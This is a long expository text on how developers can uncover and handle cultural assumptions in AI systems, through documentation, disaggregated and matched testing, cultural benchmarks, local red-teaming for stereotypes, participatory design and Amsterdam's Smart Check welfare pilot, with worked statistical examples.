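| Data statement | Which varieties of a language the data contain, and who the speakers and annotators were | Does "English" include Nigerian English? |
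| Model card | What the model is for, and how well it works for different groups and in different conditions | For which accents has anyone measured its errors? |
| CrowdWorkSheet | How they framed the labelling task, chose and paid the annotators, and handled disagreement | Did the recruiters who rated the answers share one idea of confidence? |
| Ethics sheet | What the task itself takes for granted, and who may gain or lose if a machine does it | Can anyone judge honesty from a recorded answer? |

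These documents mostly record facts, and readers have to infer the assumptions themselves. A data statement might show that every rater worked in Chicago, but a reader still has to realise that a Chicago recruiter's idea of confidence may not apply in Osaka.

Some evidence suggests that the documents help people notice problems. In an experiment that Karen Boyd published in 2021, 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. Outside experiments, developers often leave out the most useful parts. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards in 2024 and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least.

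Evidence that documents change decisions is weaker. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems. The interviewees described their organisations' fairness frameworks as fragmented, unevenly applied and often disconnected from practical work. They also had to justify time spent on fairness against deadlines and budgets, and good intentions weakened as projects went on. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they suggest one reason why a team might fill in a form and release the system unchanged. A document is more likely to affect a release if it states in advance a result that would stop the release.

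### Routine choices that hide assumptions

Developers seldom document choices they don't recognize as choices. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026) looked for such choices in four projects at a large software company headquartered in Brazil. The projects included a Brazilian Sign Language translator and a robot that applies lipstick for people with motor or visual impairments. The researchers questioned 25 professionals in the summer of 2024, followed the company's internal discussions, and read test documents from one project.

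Programmers use "code smell" for a pattern, such as the same lines copied into several places, that is not itself a fault but often points to one. The researchers call the equivalent warning signs for unfairness "bias smells", and they found six:

- **Context oversimplification:** the team trains the system in simpler conditions than it will meet. One participant described images of people against a plain background that contrasted with their skin and clothes. A system trained on them would not recognise people in a crowded shopping mall.
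- **Dataset imbalance:** some groups or categories have far fewer examples than others. A participant warned that a model could reach 90 percent accuracy and still misclassify an entire category.
- **Metrics inadequacies:** the team relies on a measure, usually overall accuracy, that hides such failures.
- **Ad hoc testing:** the team tests informally, often on data very like the training data, and leaves fairness until later or omits it.
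- **Individual diversity unawareness:** the team designs for users as if they were all alike.
- **Homogeneous team composition:** the developers have similar backgrounds, so they are less likely to question one another's assumptions.

Most of these choices are reasonable at the time. Plain backgrounds and black-and-white pictures make a model easier to train. But the participant who mentioned black-and-white pictures added, "this could become a problem in the future, right?" By then the simplification may affect the dataset, the model and the tests, and removing it would mean redoing all three.

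The study shows what one company's staff regard as warning signs, but not whether teams who watch for them build fairer systems. The interviewers also read participants a list of types of bias, which may have influenced their answers, and two of the three researchers had earlier introduced the idea of "fairness debt" that the study develops. The categories are also broad. "Context oversimplification" would cover both a missing accent and a missing darkroom, so a team that notices this warning sign still has to work out which belief caused it.

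### An assumption register

Developers can keep a register with a row for each important design choice. The example below is for an invented tool that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100 and passes candidates who score at least 60.

| Design choice | Belief it rests on | Where the belief may fail | Test | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the score when candidates describe what they personally achieved | Capable people claim credit | Where people credit their team | Change "I" to "we" in 200 answers and leave the other facts alone | The average score falls by 2 points or more |
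| Lower the score for long pauses | People who know the answer give it at once | Where a pause shows respect for the question, or when people use a second language | Add three seconds of silence before 200 answers | The average score falls by 2 points or more |
| Score a machine transcript | The software understands every accent equally well | Among second-language speakers | Score the machine's transcripts and corrected ones for 700 people in each accent group | Correction changes the pass or fail result for 3 percent or more of any group |
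| Show the transcript to recruiters | Recruiters blame the software for its mistakes | Where recruiters are busy and do not play the recording | Show recruiters the same answers with correct and faulty transcripts | Faulty transcripts lower recruiters' ratings by 2 points or more |
| Reward looking into the camera | Eye contact shows honesty | Where looking down shows respect, or when candidates are blind | Pair the same audio with two videos of the speaker | The average score differs by 2 points or more |
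| Train on ratings from recruiters in one country | Recruiters everywhere want the same qualities | In any other country where employers use the tool | Ask ten local recruiters to rate 200 answers without seeing the scores | The tool agrees with local recruiters clearly less often than they agree with one another |

Research supports two of these rows directly. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* found that the accuracy of AI transcription varied with speakers' first language, while human experts' understanding did not. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and the content. A candidate whose accent the software handles badly could therefore be marked down by both the tool and a recruiter who reads the transcript.

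A two-point limit can still let many candidates fail who would otherwise pass. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. About 8 percent of candidates then score between 60 and 62, and losing two points would make them all fail. The team should decide whether that is tolerable before seeing any results, because it is easy to find reasons for a looser limit once a launch depends on it.

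The rule also has to cover uncertain results. If the team blocks release only when a test finds a statistically significant fall, a worse tool can pass because the team tested too few answers to detect the fall. It is safer to release the tool only if the test results rule out a fall of two points.

### Separate results for each group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each group or setting instead of as one average. A Stanford-led study of assessments on the hiring platform pymetrics shows why the setting matters as well as the group (reported in General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*). About 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits had not detected significant racial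 disparities because they combined the outcomes for different positions.

An invented example shows how combining positions can hide a gap.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales job | 80 of 100 pass (80%) | 180 of 300 pass (60%) |
| Analyst job | 120 of 300 pass (40%) | 20 of 100 pass (20%) |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 pass (50%) | 200 of 400 pass (50%) |

Group B's pass rate is 20 points lower for each job, but the combined rates are identical because most of group B applied for the job that was easier to get. A common American guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Group B falls below that line for both jobs (three-quarters and one-half), but an auditor who checked only the combined rates would miss this.

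The groups also have to fit the place. The American category "Asian", for example, puts a candidate from Osaka together with one from Lahore, though the two may have very different ideas of a good interview. Narrower groups are more informative but contain fewer people, and candidates may not want to tell an employer their caste or religion.

Small groups give very imprecise results. If the tool agrees with recruiters on a share *p* of *n* candidates, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is about

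1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 80 percent agreement in a group of 50, the margin of error is 11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 69 and 91 percent. If agreement were 88 percent among 1,000 candidates from the majority, the measured gap would be 8 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from 19 points against the small group to 3 points in its favour. To cut the small group's margin to 3 points, the team would need about 680 people from that group. If it split the original 50 evenly into men and women, the margin for each half would be almost 16 points.

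Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a tool treated 20 groups identically and the team ran a separate test on each at the 95 percent confidence level, the team would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false alarm. Statistical corrections reduce this risk, but they make real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. Developers can also pool information across groups with a multilevel model, as researchers have done for safety ratings.

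A gap between groups does not show what caused it. Group B might pause more, credit colleagues more or have less experience. A tool can also be biased without producing a gap. Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, point out that testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs may miss biases that cancel out. If the tool penalised a group's pauses and rewarded its formal vocabulary, the group's average could look fair while its informal speakers did badly.

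The comparison itself can contain a cultural assumption. Barcomb and colleagues object that testers often treat the majority group's performance as the standard and everyone else's as a shortfall. Suppose candidates who claim credit average 75 and equally capable candidates who credit their team average 65. The tool might be underrating the second group or overrating the first, and developers can't determine which from the averages alone. The paper is a research agenda and includes no experiment measuring how often this misleads testers, but the problem arises whenever a team chooses a reference group.

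### Changing one feature at a time

A matched test can show whether a particular feature changes the result. Testers make two versions of an input that differ only in that feature and compare the system's outputs. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which speakers with different accents read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models scored Chinese and Nigerian voices lower than American and British ones. Because the script was the same, differences in experience or in the quality of the answers cannot explain that result.

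Matching also makes a test more precise. If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing 50 people with one accent to 50 with another gives a margin of error of about 3.9 points for the gap. If the team instead used 50 scripts in both accents, and the difference between the two versions of a script had a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin would be about 0.8 points. The matched test could detect the two-point fall in the register, but the unmatched test probably could not.

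That calculation accounts only for random variation between scripts. If one person supplies all the recordings in an accent, the team cannot separate the effect of the accent from that of the person's voice, however many scripts that person reads. The team needs several speakers for each accent.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used cloned voices to give three speech models the same words in six English accents, and had an AI judge rate the models' answers. LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness was 0.59 points higher for the best-scoring accent, Southern British, than for the lowest, Eastern European. For Qwen3-Omni, the spread was only 0.14 points. When the judge had to choose between answers to two accents, answers to Eastern European voices won 31.6 percent of the time and lost overall to those for every other accent.

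The models remained polite to everyone, and 88 percent of the respectfulness comparisons were ties. The difference was in how useful the advice was, so a team that tested only for rudeness would have found almost nothing. The results also depended on how the judge was asked to compare answers. When it picked the best and worst from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. In a separate check, 18 human judges were more sensitive to the differences than the AI judge, so a team that uses only an AI judge may underestimate a gap.

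Accent also matters more for some tasks than others. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real speakers to measure how far models' answers shifted with accent. On a collection with 24 speakers, the shift was largest when models gave advice, at 8.25 on the paper's scale, and smallest when they reviewed job candidates, at 1.97. The same two tasks ranked highest and lowest on a different collection of recordings. The hiring result could still be harmful, since even a small shift can decide who passes. But because the shift varies by task, a test on one task is a poor guide to another.

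Tests with a single correct answer may show little effect of accent. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model's accuracy on spoken English questions ranged only from 78.75 to 80.5 percent across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by between 1 and 5.25 points, so the order often mattered more than the accent. Developers who tested for accent bias only with such questions could conclude that their model was fair and then use it to score interviews, where no answer key constrains its judgement.

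It is difficult to change only one feature. *Lost in Transcription* used AI voices to give the same videos of South Asian men either a Hindi or an American accent. The researchers kept the software's default settings for the Hindi voices, which preserved or slightly amplified the character of the original voice. For the American voices, they reduced two settings to zero so that the American accent would dominate. The two sets of voices may therefore have differed in liveliness as well as accent. Recording real speakers avoids the need for artificial voices, but the recordings vary in speed, pitch and microphone.

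Matched tests that vary only one feature can also miss the effects of combinations, a weakness Barcomb and colleagues warn about. A tool might penalise Nigerian women more than you would expect from its separate results for Nigerians and for women. Testing five accents, two genders and three lengths of pause together would require 30 versions of every script. For some features, no neutral pair exists. Replacing "I" with "we" barely alters the wording but changes what the candidate claims to have done, so people may reasonably disagree about whether the two answers deserve equal marks.

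### Cultural benchmarks

A team that builds a general chatbot cannot write a register for every community that may use it, but ready-made benchmarks can cover more of them. SEA-SafeguardBench, for example, tests filters that detect harmful requests and answers. Its human-checked examples cover eight languages and include dangers specific to Southeast Asia. Both filters and leading language models did worse on the Southeast Asian material than on English texts. Developers who had tested only in English would have overestimated how well their filter protected users in the region.

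Many benchmarks have assumptions of their own. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked 20 benchmarks for six faults, although their table lists 21. They marked 20 of the 21 as relying on online sources, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, that overrepresent urban, Western and digitally literate people. They marked 16 as using a few annotators to represent a whole group, and six as treating countries as cultures. SeaExam, for instance, combines Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE uses Arabic to represent "Middle Eastern culture".

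Six benchmarks in the table also assume that a culture has one correct answer, which overlooks disagreement within it. For Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, people explained their judgements and gave varied reasons, but models still learn from the most common answers. Seven benchmarks reduce moral judgements to survey-style scales or yes-or-no choices, and results from these formats change with wording and layout. The last fault is a lack of context. The paper's table and text differ slightly on which benchmarks have this fault, so the counts are best read as rough.

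The most popular benchmarks also test what a model can recall more than how it acts. A model could correctly state that people in a country prefer modest answers in interviews and still give a modest candidate from that country a low score. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite research in which models expressed little bias when asked directly but still treated social groups differently in simulations. They want researchers to observe models in realistic situations that include details such as tone, history and who has power over whom.

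The other proposed remedies change how people make the tests. Social scientists would help lead every stage, from defining the problem to judging the results. The tests would treat nationality as one layer of culture, alongside religion, migration and local ties. Annotators could use continuous scales, tell stories and record dissent, and the benchmark would mark disputed questions instead of reducing them to one answer. Community members would help write and check the scenarios.

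This would make benchmarks slower to build and harder to score. A developer can run a multiple-choice test overnight on every new version of a model, but somebody has to read an open-ended interview. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that surveys allow comparisons across many populations and that national categories are useful for some purposes, such as regulation. They also praise BLEnD, a benchmark covering 16 regions and 13 languages, for using current knowledge from the communities themselves, though their table lists it as having three of the six faults. They chose the benchmarks by hand and did not test whether better ones lead to better products.

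Imperfect benchmarks are therefore worth keeping for finding failures. A model that cannot say what people eat at a festival probably should not be used to plan one, and developers can use a sudden drop in the score after an update to decide where to look. A high score is much less informative, because it may reflect recall or agreement with an unrepresentative group of annotators. A team could reasonably block a release because of a low score, while always requiring more than a high score to approve one.

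### Red-teaming by local experts

In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can follow up a strange answer and invent a new test on the spot. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised a multicultural red-teaming exercise in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Participants from nine Asian countries, including experts in languages and cultures, tried to draw stereotypes out of four language models in English and in their own languages.

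Local experts know which questions are likely to touch on a stereotype, and they can recognise one in an answer that an outsider would find harmless. A tester in California might take a remark that people from a certain province are "good with money" as a compliment, while someone who grew up in a neighbouring province might recognise it as an old insult. Testing in the local language also matters, because a filter that catches the remark in English may miss it in Thai.

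Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it cannot measure how often ordinary users will encounter it. Testers are deliberately trying to cause failures, and how many they find depends partly on their persistence. If 40 testers get harmful answers from one model and 20 get them from another, the first model may have had more inventive testers. To estimate frequency, developers could turn each successful attack into a fixed set of test questions, or measure the same failure on a random sample of ordinary requests.

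Experts' knowledge and judgments also depend on their place within a culture. A university linguist from Jakarta may know little about how people in a village in Papua speak to officials, and two experts from the same city may disagree about whether an answer is offensive. Developers should record both opinions and the reasons for them, because keeping a single verdict would repeat the mistake of treating one annotator's view as the whole community's.

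### An assumption nobody thought to test

Suppose every interview begins with "Tell me about yourself", and the tool gives high marks to candidates who start with their work. Nobody on the team sees this as a design choice, because everyone they know answers that way. But some candidates come from places where it is polite to start with your home town and family, and the tool marks them down for going off topic.

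The register has no row for this belief, so it triggers no test. The matched tests cannot expose it either, because every script the team wrote begins with work, and changing the accent or adding a pause doesn't alter that. The model could correctly answer a benchmark question about greetings in different countries and still make the assumption. A local red-teamer might discover the problem by answering naturally, unless the instructions told them to look only for insults and stereotypes.

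Disaggregated results are more likely to expose the problem, because they can reveal a gap that nobody predicted. But the team would need to have recorded where candidates grew up and tested enough people from each place. If it had grouped them only by race and gender, the affected candidates might be scattered across every group. Barcomb and colleagues add that some biases may never be found, because the communities they affect most are also those most often excluded from designing the tests.

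Several participants in the study by de Souza Santos and colleagues recommended more varied teams for this reason. One said that when a group is not represented in development, understanding its needs later takes much more effort and money. This is plausible, but it is professional opinion. The study did not compare the faults that different teams found. People from different countries may also have learned the same habits at the same universities and employers.

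A team can also start with results instead of beliefs. It could read the 100 answers on which the tool's scores differed most from those of local recruiters, without deciding in advance what to look for. If many of the answers that the tool scored low and recruiters scored high opened with the candidate's home town, someone would probably notice. But this works only where local recruiters' judgments differ from the tool's scores. Recruiters who had learned to interview from the same American handbook as the developers would mark down the same candidates, and only the candidates could explain what had gone wrong.

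## Consulting affected people and running pilots

The people a system affects often know things about its subject that developers and their tests can't supply. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain and 17 current or former residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu in southern India. Participants judged generated pictures of objects from their own lives, and the researchers turned their reasons into checklists. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write checklists for the same objects. GPT-4o's checklist for a braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading notes by touch, required a display for visual feedback. A sighted reviewer might have missed this error, but the blind participants judged each picture by imagining how they would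 use the device.

Affected people can also say whether they want a system at all, which no accuracy test can show.

### Degrees of involvement

Suppose a city plans to screen welfare applications with software. Officials might only tell benefit recipients about the plan, or they might consult them, which means asking for opinions that officials can ignore. With more involvement, recipients would help choose the data and decide which errors matter most. At the highest level of involvement, recipients would decide whether the project went ahead.

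In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most of the projects had consulted people about particular details but hadn't let them make important design decisions. The researchers often wanted to do more but lacked time and money, and some used stand-ins, including algorithms, for the people affected.

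*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects and found people involved in defining the problem in 85 of them, but in training the model in only 16. It included only projects that documented a way for people to influence decisions, so the first figure may overstate how common such involvement is in AI projects generally.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI when it built Smart Check, a tool to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers already screened every application. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing the tool in 2019. It wanted to run fewer investigations,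 find errors in a larger share of them, and reduce bias.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers avoided postcodes because they can indicate ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each data point contributed to a score. An explainable model can still contain a cultural assumption. For example, counting addresses could penalise someone who moves between relatives' homes for reasons unrelated to fraud.

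Before using its welfare fraud model live, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
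| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women.

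The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but made the model worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias reversed direction. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

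| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The extra investigations may be due to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations but not necessarily removed the new bias.

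The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The Lighthouse figures are more detailed, but city staff calculated them on data that the reporters could not see, and the staff could not fully reproduce some of their earlier results.

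The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose it included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, which is 22 percent more. The gap would be 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it could be due to chance. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the city would have needed about 7,600 people of each sex.

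The pilot also did not provide a clear comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced their screening, while the Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an official description of the tool, says that an employee checked the applications the model had flagged, which may explain the difference. That check is a safeguard, but it does not show which applications caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

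In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city then went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were biased.

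### What the Participation Council objected to

In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had advised the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to the use of so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. By its figures, only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

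The city removed age and some other variables, which dealt with part of the first objection, but continued with the project. Reweighting could not resolve the objection to using personal data in this way, because a model that made equal errors for every group would still profile every applicant. If the pilot had found no bias, the council would have had the same reason to oppose the system, but the city would probably have kept it because the council could only advise.

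A defender of Smart Check could reply that caseworkers were already screening everyone and that the tool was meant to spare people needless investigations. Applicants were still under suspicion after it was stopped. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the old process also discriminated, but she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build a system to find people entitled to benefits who had not applied.

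### Whether other people can speak for benefit recipients

A city might try to avoid such conflicts by surveying the public or asking sympathetic officials what recipients would want. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in three studies to test whether other people can judge correctly what recipients would want.

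In the first, 987 Americans, some of whom claimed benefits, compared a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI system that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more claims. They rated 36 combinations of speed and error rate from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others answered as they thought the other group would. On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. But benefit claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings by 6.4 points.

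The second study recruited 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Participants earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction of the other group's answers. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI, by 4.2 points, while claimants' predictions about non-claimants were not significantly wrong. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference.

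In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. Claimants also misjudged non-claimants by 4.8 points in the first study, so the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse comes mainly from Britain. But non-claimants erred in the same direction in both rating studies, so a city that relied on their estimates would overestimate recipients' support for AI. Claimants' answers varied, so replacing an official with one claimant would not solve the problem.

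### Thick evaluation

Group discussion can reveal reasons that a rating scale leaves out. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups about image generators with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. The participants suggested prompts and discussed the resulting pictures. A prompt for the Bangladesh Liberation War produced men in turbans, and one participant thought they looked more like Indian soldiers. A prompt for a day in Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, without the city's markets and old woodwork.

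Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, developed the method further with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, commented on the pictures alone, and then discussed them in a workshop lasting about four hours. The researchers call this "thick evaluation", after the anthropologists' "thick" description. They found that participants judged the pictures in five ways:

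- **Incorrectness:** a real object looks wrong, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness:** something people expect is absent, such as beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka.
- **Specificity:** the details belong to another group, such as a sari from the wrong region.
- **Coherence:** the parts do not fit together, such as women wearing jewellery at a press club where women go to protest.
- **Connotation:** the picture suggests something unwelcome, such as a Pakistan where every man has a beard.

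Automatic measures are best suited to the first of these. People may object to seeing a beard on every man, even if each beard is perfectly drawn. Ideas of diversity also vary by place. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, wanted to see non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs as well as women in hijabs.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) compared automatic scores with ratings from representatives of three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. The representatives rated generated pictures of people from their communities. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.13 with their ratings, compared with 0.22 to 0.50 for a model trained on each representative's own ratings.

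### Criticisms of participation

Critics warn that developers may consult people only to make a finished decision look legitimate. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls this "participation-washing". *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after others have fixed the goals and data. Amsterdam first presented its plan to the Participation Council about two years after design began. Remedies include involving people earlier and making their influence checkable. Mushkani proposes that projects record who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how. In Amsterdam, such a record would show that the council changed the variables but not the decision to proceed.

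Participation is also work, and developers may get it free or cheaply. One remedy is to pay participants, as Qadri and colleagues did in 2023, giving each the local equivalent of $300. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to the changes it led to, which would also help establish what people are owed. But fair rates are hard to set across countries. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, less than £5, for workshops of the same length. Payment also leaves open who controls the results. At one of the workshops for artists described in *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026), participants could choose whether to make their datasets available for training future models.

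The people who take part may not be typical of their community. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 participants, who all spoke English, may have been mostly urban and upper-class. The disability study relied on one representative per organisation. The researchers defend this by saying that each representative had first worked with members to agree on how they wanted to be shown. That gives the representative some authority, but one set of ratings cannot show which members disagreed. When the representative of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings had an agreement score of only 0.54, where 1 would be perfect.

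Communities also disagree among themselves. Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures. The researchers left contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, out of their checklists. This keeps a checklist usable but hides the dispute. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, some participants wanted pictures to counter the idea that the country is backward, while others wanted stray cats and electricity poles left in. Discussion helped participants understand one another's aims but did not always produce agreement. *The urban right to AI* recommends documenting such disputes instead of suppressing them.

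Thick evaluation is slow, and Qadri and colleagues accept that it does not scale easily. Developers could use workshops to learn what matters to people and automatic tests to check the parts of this that software can measure.

### What a pilot needs

A pilot can reveal problems that nobody mentioned in a workshop, such as the lighting in the Thai eye clinics. But it also exposes people to a system that may harm them. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Developers can reduce the risk by first running the system without acting on its results, as Amsterdam did. A live pilot then needs a comparison group, a stopping rule and a way for people to complain.

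Amsterdam could have created a comparison group by randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers over the same months. Investigators could then have examined the flagged applications from both groups without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. They would also have needed to check a random sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many cases each process missed. This design would have shown whether the model did better than the caseworkers.

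The team should agree on a stopping rule before it sees any results. The rule might end the pilot if the model wrongly flags any listed group at least 3 percentage points more often than caseworkers do. The pilot then has to be large enough to detect such a gap. No pilot can meet the alderman's standard of certainty that there is no discrimination, and the caseworkers did not meet it either. The rule should also specify who can stop the pilot for non-statistical reasons. If the Participation Council had held that power, its objection to profiling would have counted even if the error rates had been equal.

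A complaints route works only if people can discover an error and get it corrected, which was difficult for overcharged households in Kenya. In Dong and colleagues' study, telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their willingness to use AI, so a right of appeal does not replace asking people beforehand. Complaints can still reveal faults that no one thought to measure, such as a penalty for having lived at several addresses. But people who depend on a benefit may be afraid to complain, so the team should also interview a random sample of applicants who have not complained.

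## Deciding what to do about an assumption once it is found

Developers who find a cultural assumption may have good reason to keep it. A system that judges politeness, offence or need has to use some standard, so removing one assumption usually means replacing it with another. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, argues that neutral systems are impossible and that developers should make a system's biases visible and open to challenge. On this view, some biases should stay, such as the condemnation of human trafficking that most societies share. A system that lost this bias could do serious harm. Few people would dispute that example, but a recruiter's preference for quick answers is harder to judge.

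### Four questions for sorting assumptions

1. Who bears the error? If the people who hold a belief also pay for its mistakes, they have a reason to correct it.
2. Can the people who bear the error notice it and contest it?
3. Can anyone reverse it? A platform can restore a deleted post, but nobody can give a patient back a missed operation.
4. Would the people affected accept the reason for the assumption? Someone who fails a driving test may resent the result and still agree that drivers must be able to read road signs.

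The table applies these questions to three earlier cases.

| Assumption | Who bears the error | Can they notice and contest it? | Can anyone reverse it? | Would they accept the reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss scenes contain snow | Mainly the person who wanted the picture | Yes, at a glance | Yes, with a new request | Probably | Mostly harmless |
| An unclear eye photograph calls for a trip to a specialist | The patient | They notice, but can rarely argue | Not the lost day's pay | More likely if the hospital is near | Defensible in some places |
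| A household with a radio has money to spare | The household | Rarely, because few people can read the formula | Not if a hospital has turned someone away | Not if the radio dates from a better year | Must go |

An assumption is harmless if the people affected by its errors can see and easily undo them. It is defensible if the errors are more serious but the people affected accept the reason for it. Developers must remove it if those people reject the reason and have no effective way to contest the result. If they reject the reason but can contest the result, developers might keep the assumption for a time, provided that complaints lead to corrections. Developers can keep the system running while they fix the assumption only if the damage is reversible.

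Developers who guess the fourth answer can easily get it wrong. People who had never claimed benefits, for example, overestimated claimants' enthusiasm for AI. Asking people directly is better, but those who depend on a service may accept a poor reason because they expect nothing better, so developers should describe a realistic alternative when they ask. The test also covers only one error at a time, so it can miss small effects that add up. For example, a writer can ignore any single autocomplete suggestion, but such suggestions made essays by Indian and American writers more alike.

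### Remedies, costs and failures

| Remedy | Example | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target | Predict illness instead of medical spending | New data, and sometimes a new survey | The new target is also a proxy |
| Relabel | Have a second community label the same messages | Annotators' time and pay | One group's majority replaces another's |
| Build local versions | Train a separate politeness tool for each country | Data, testing and upkeep for every version | Everyone in a country gets the same treatment |
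| Offer several answers | Give both religious and secular advice on grief | Longer answers | Weak views appear as strong as well-supported ones |
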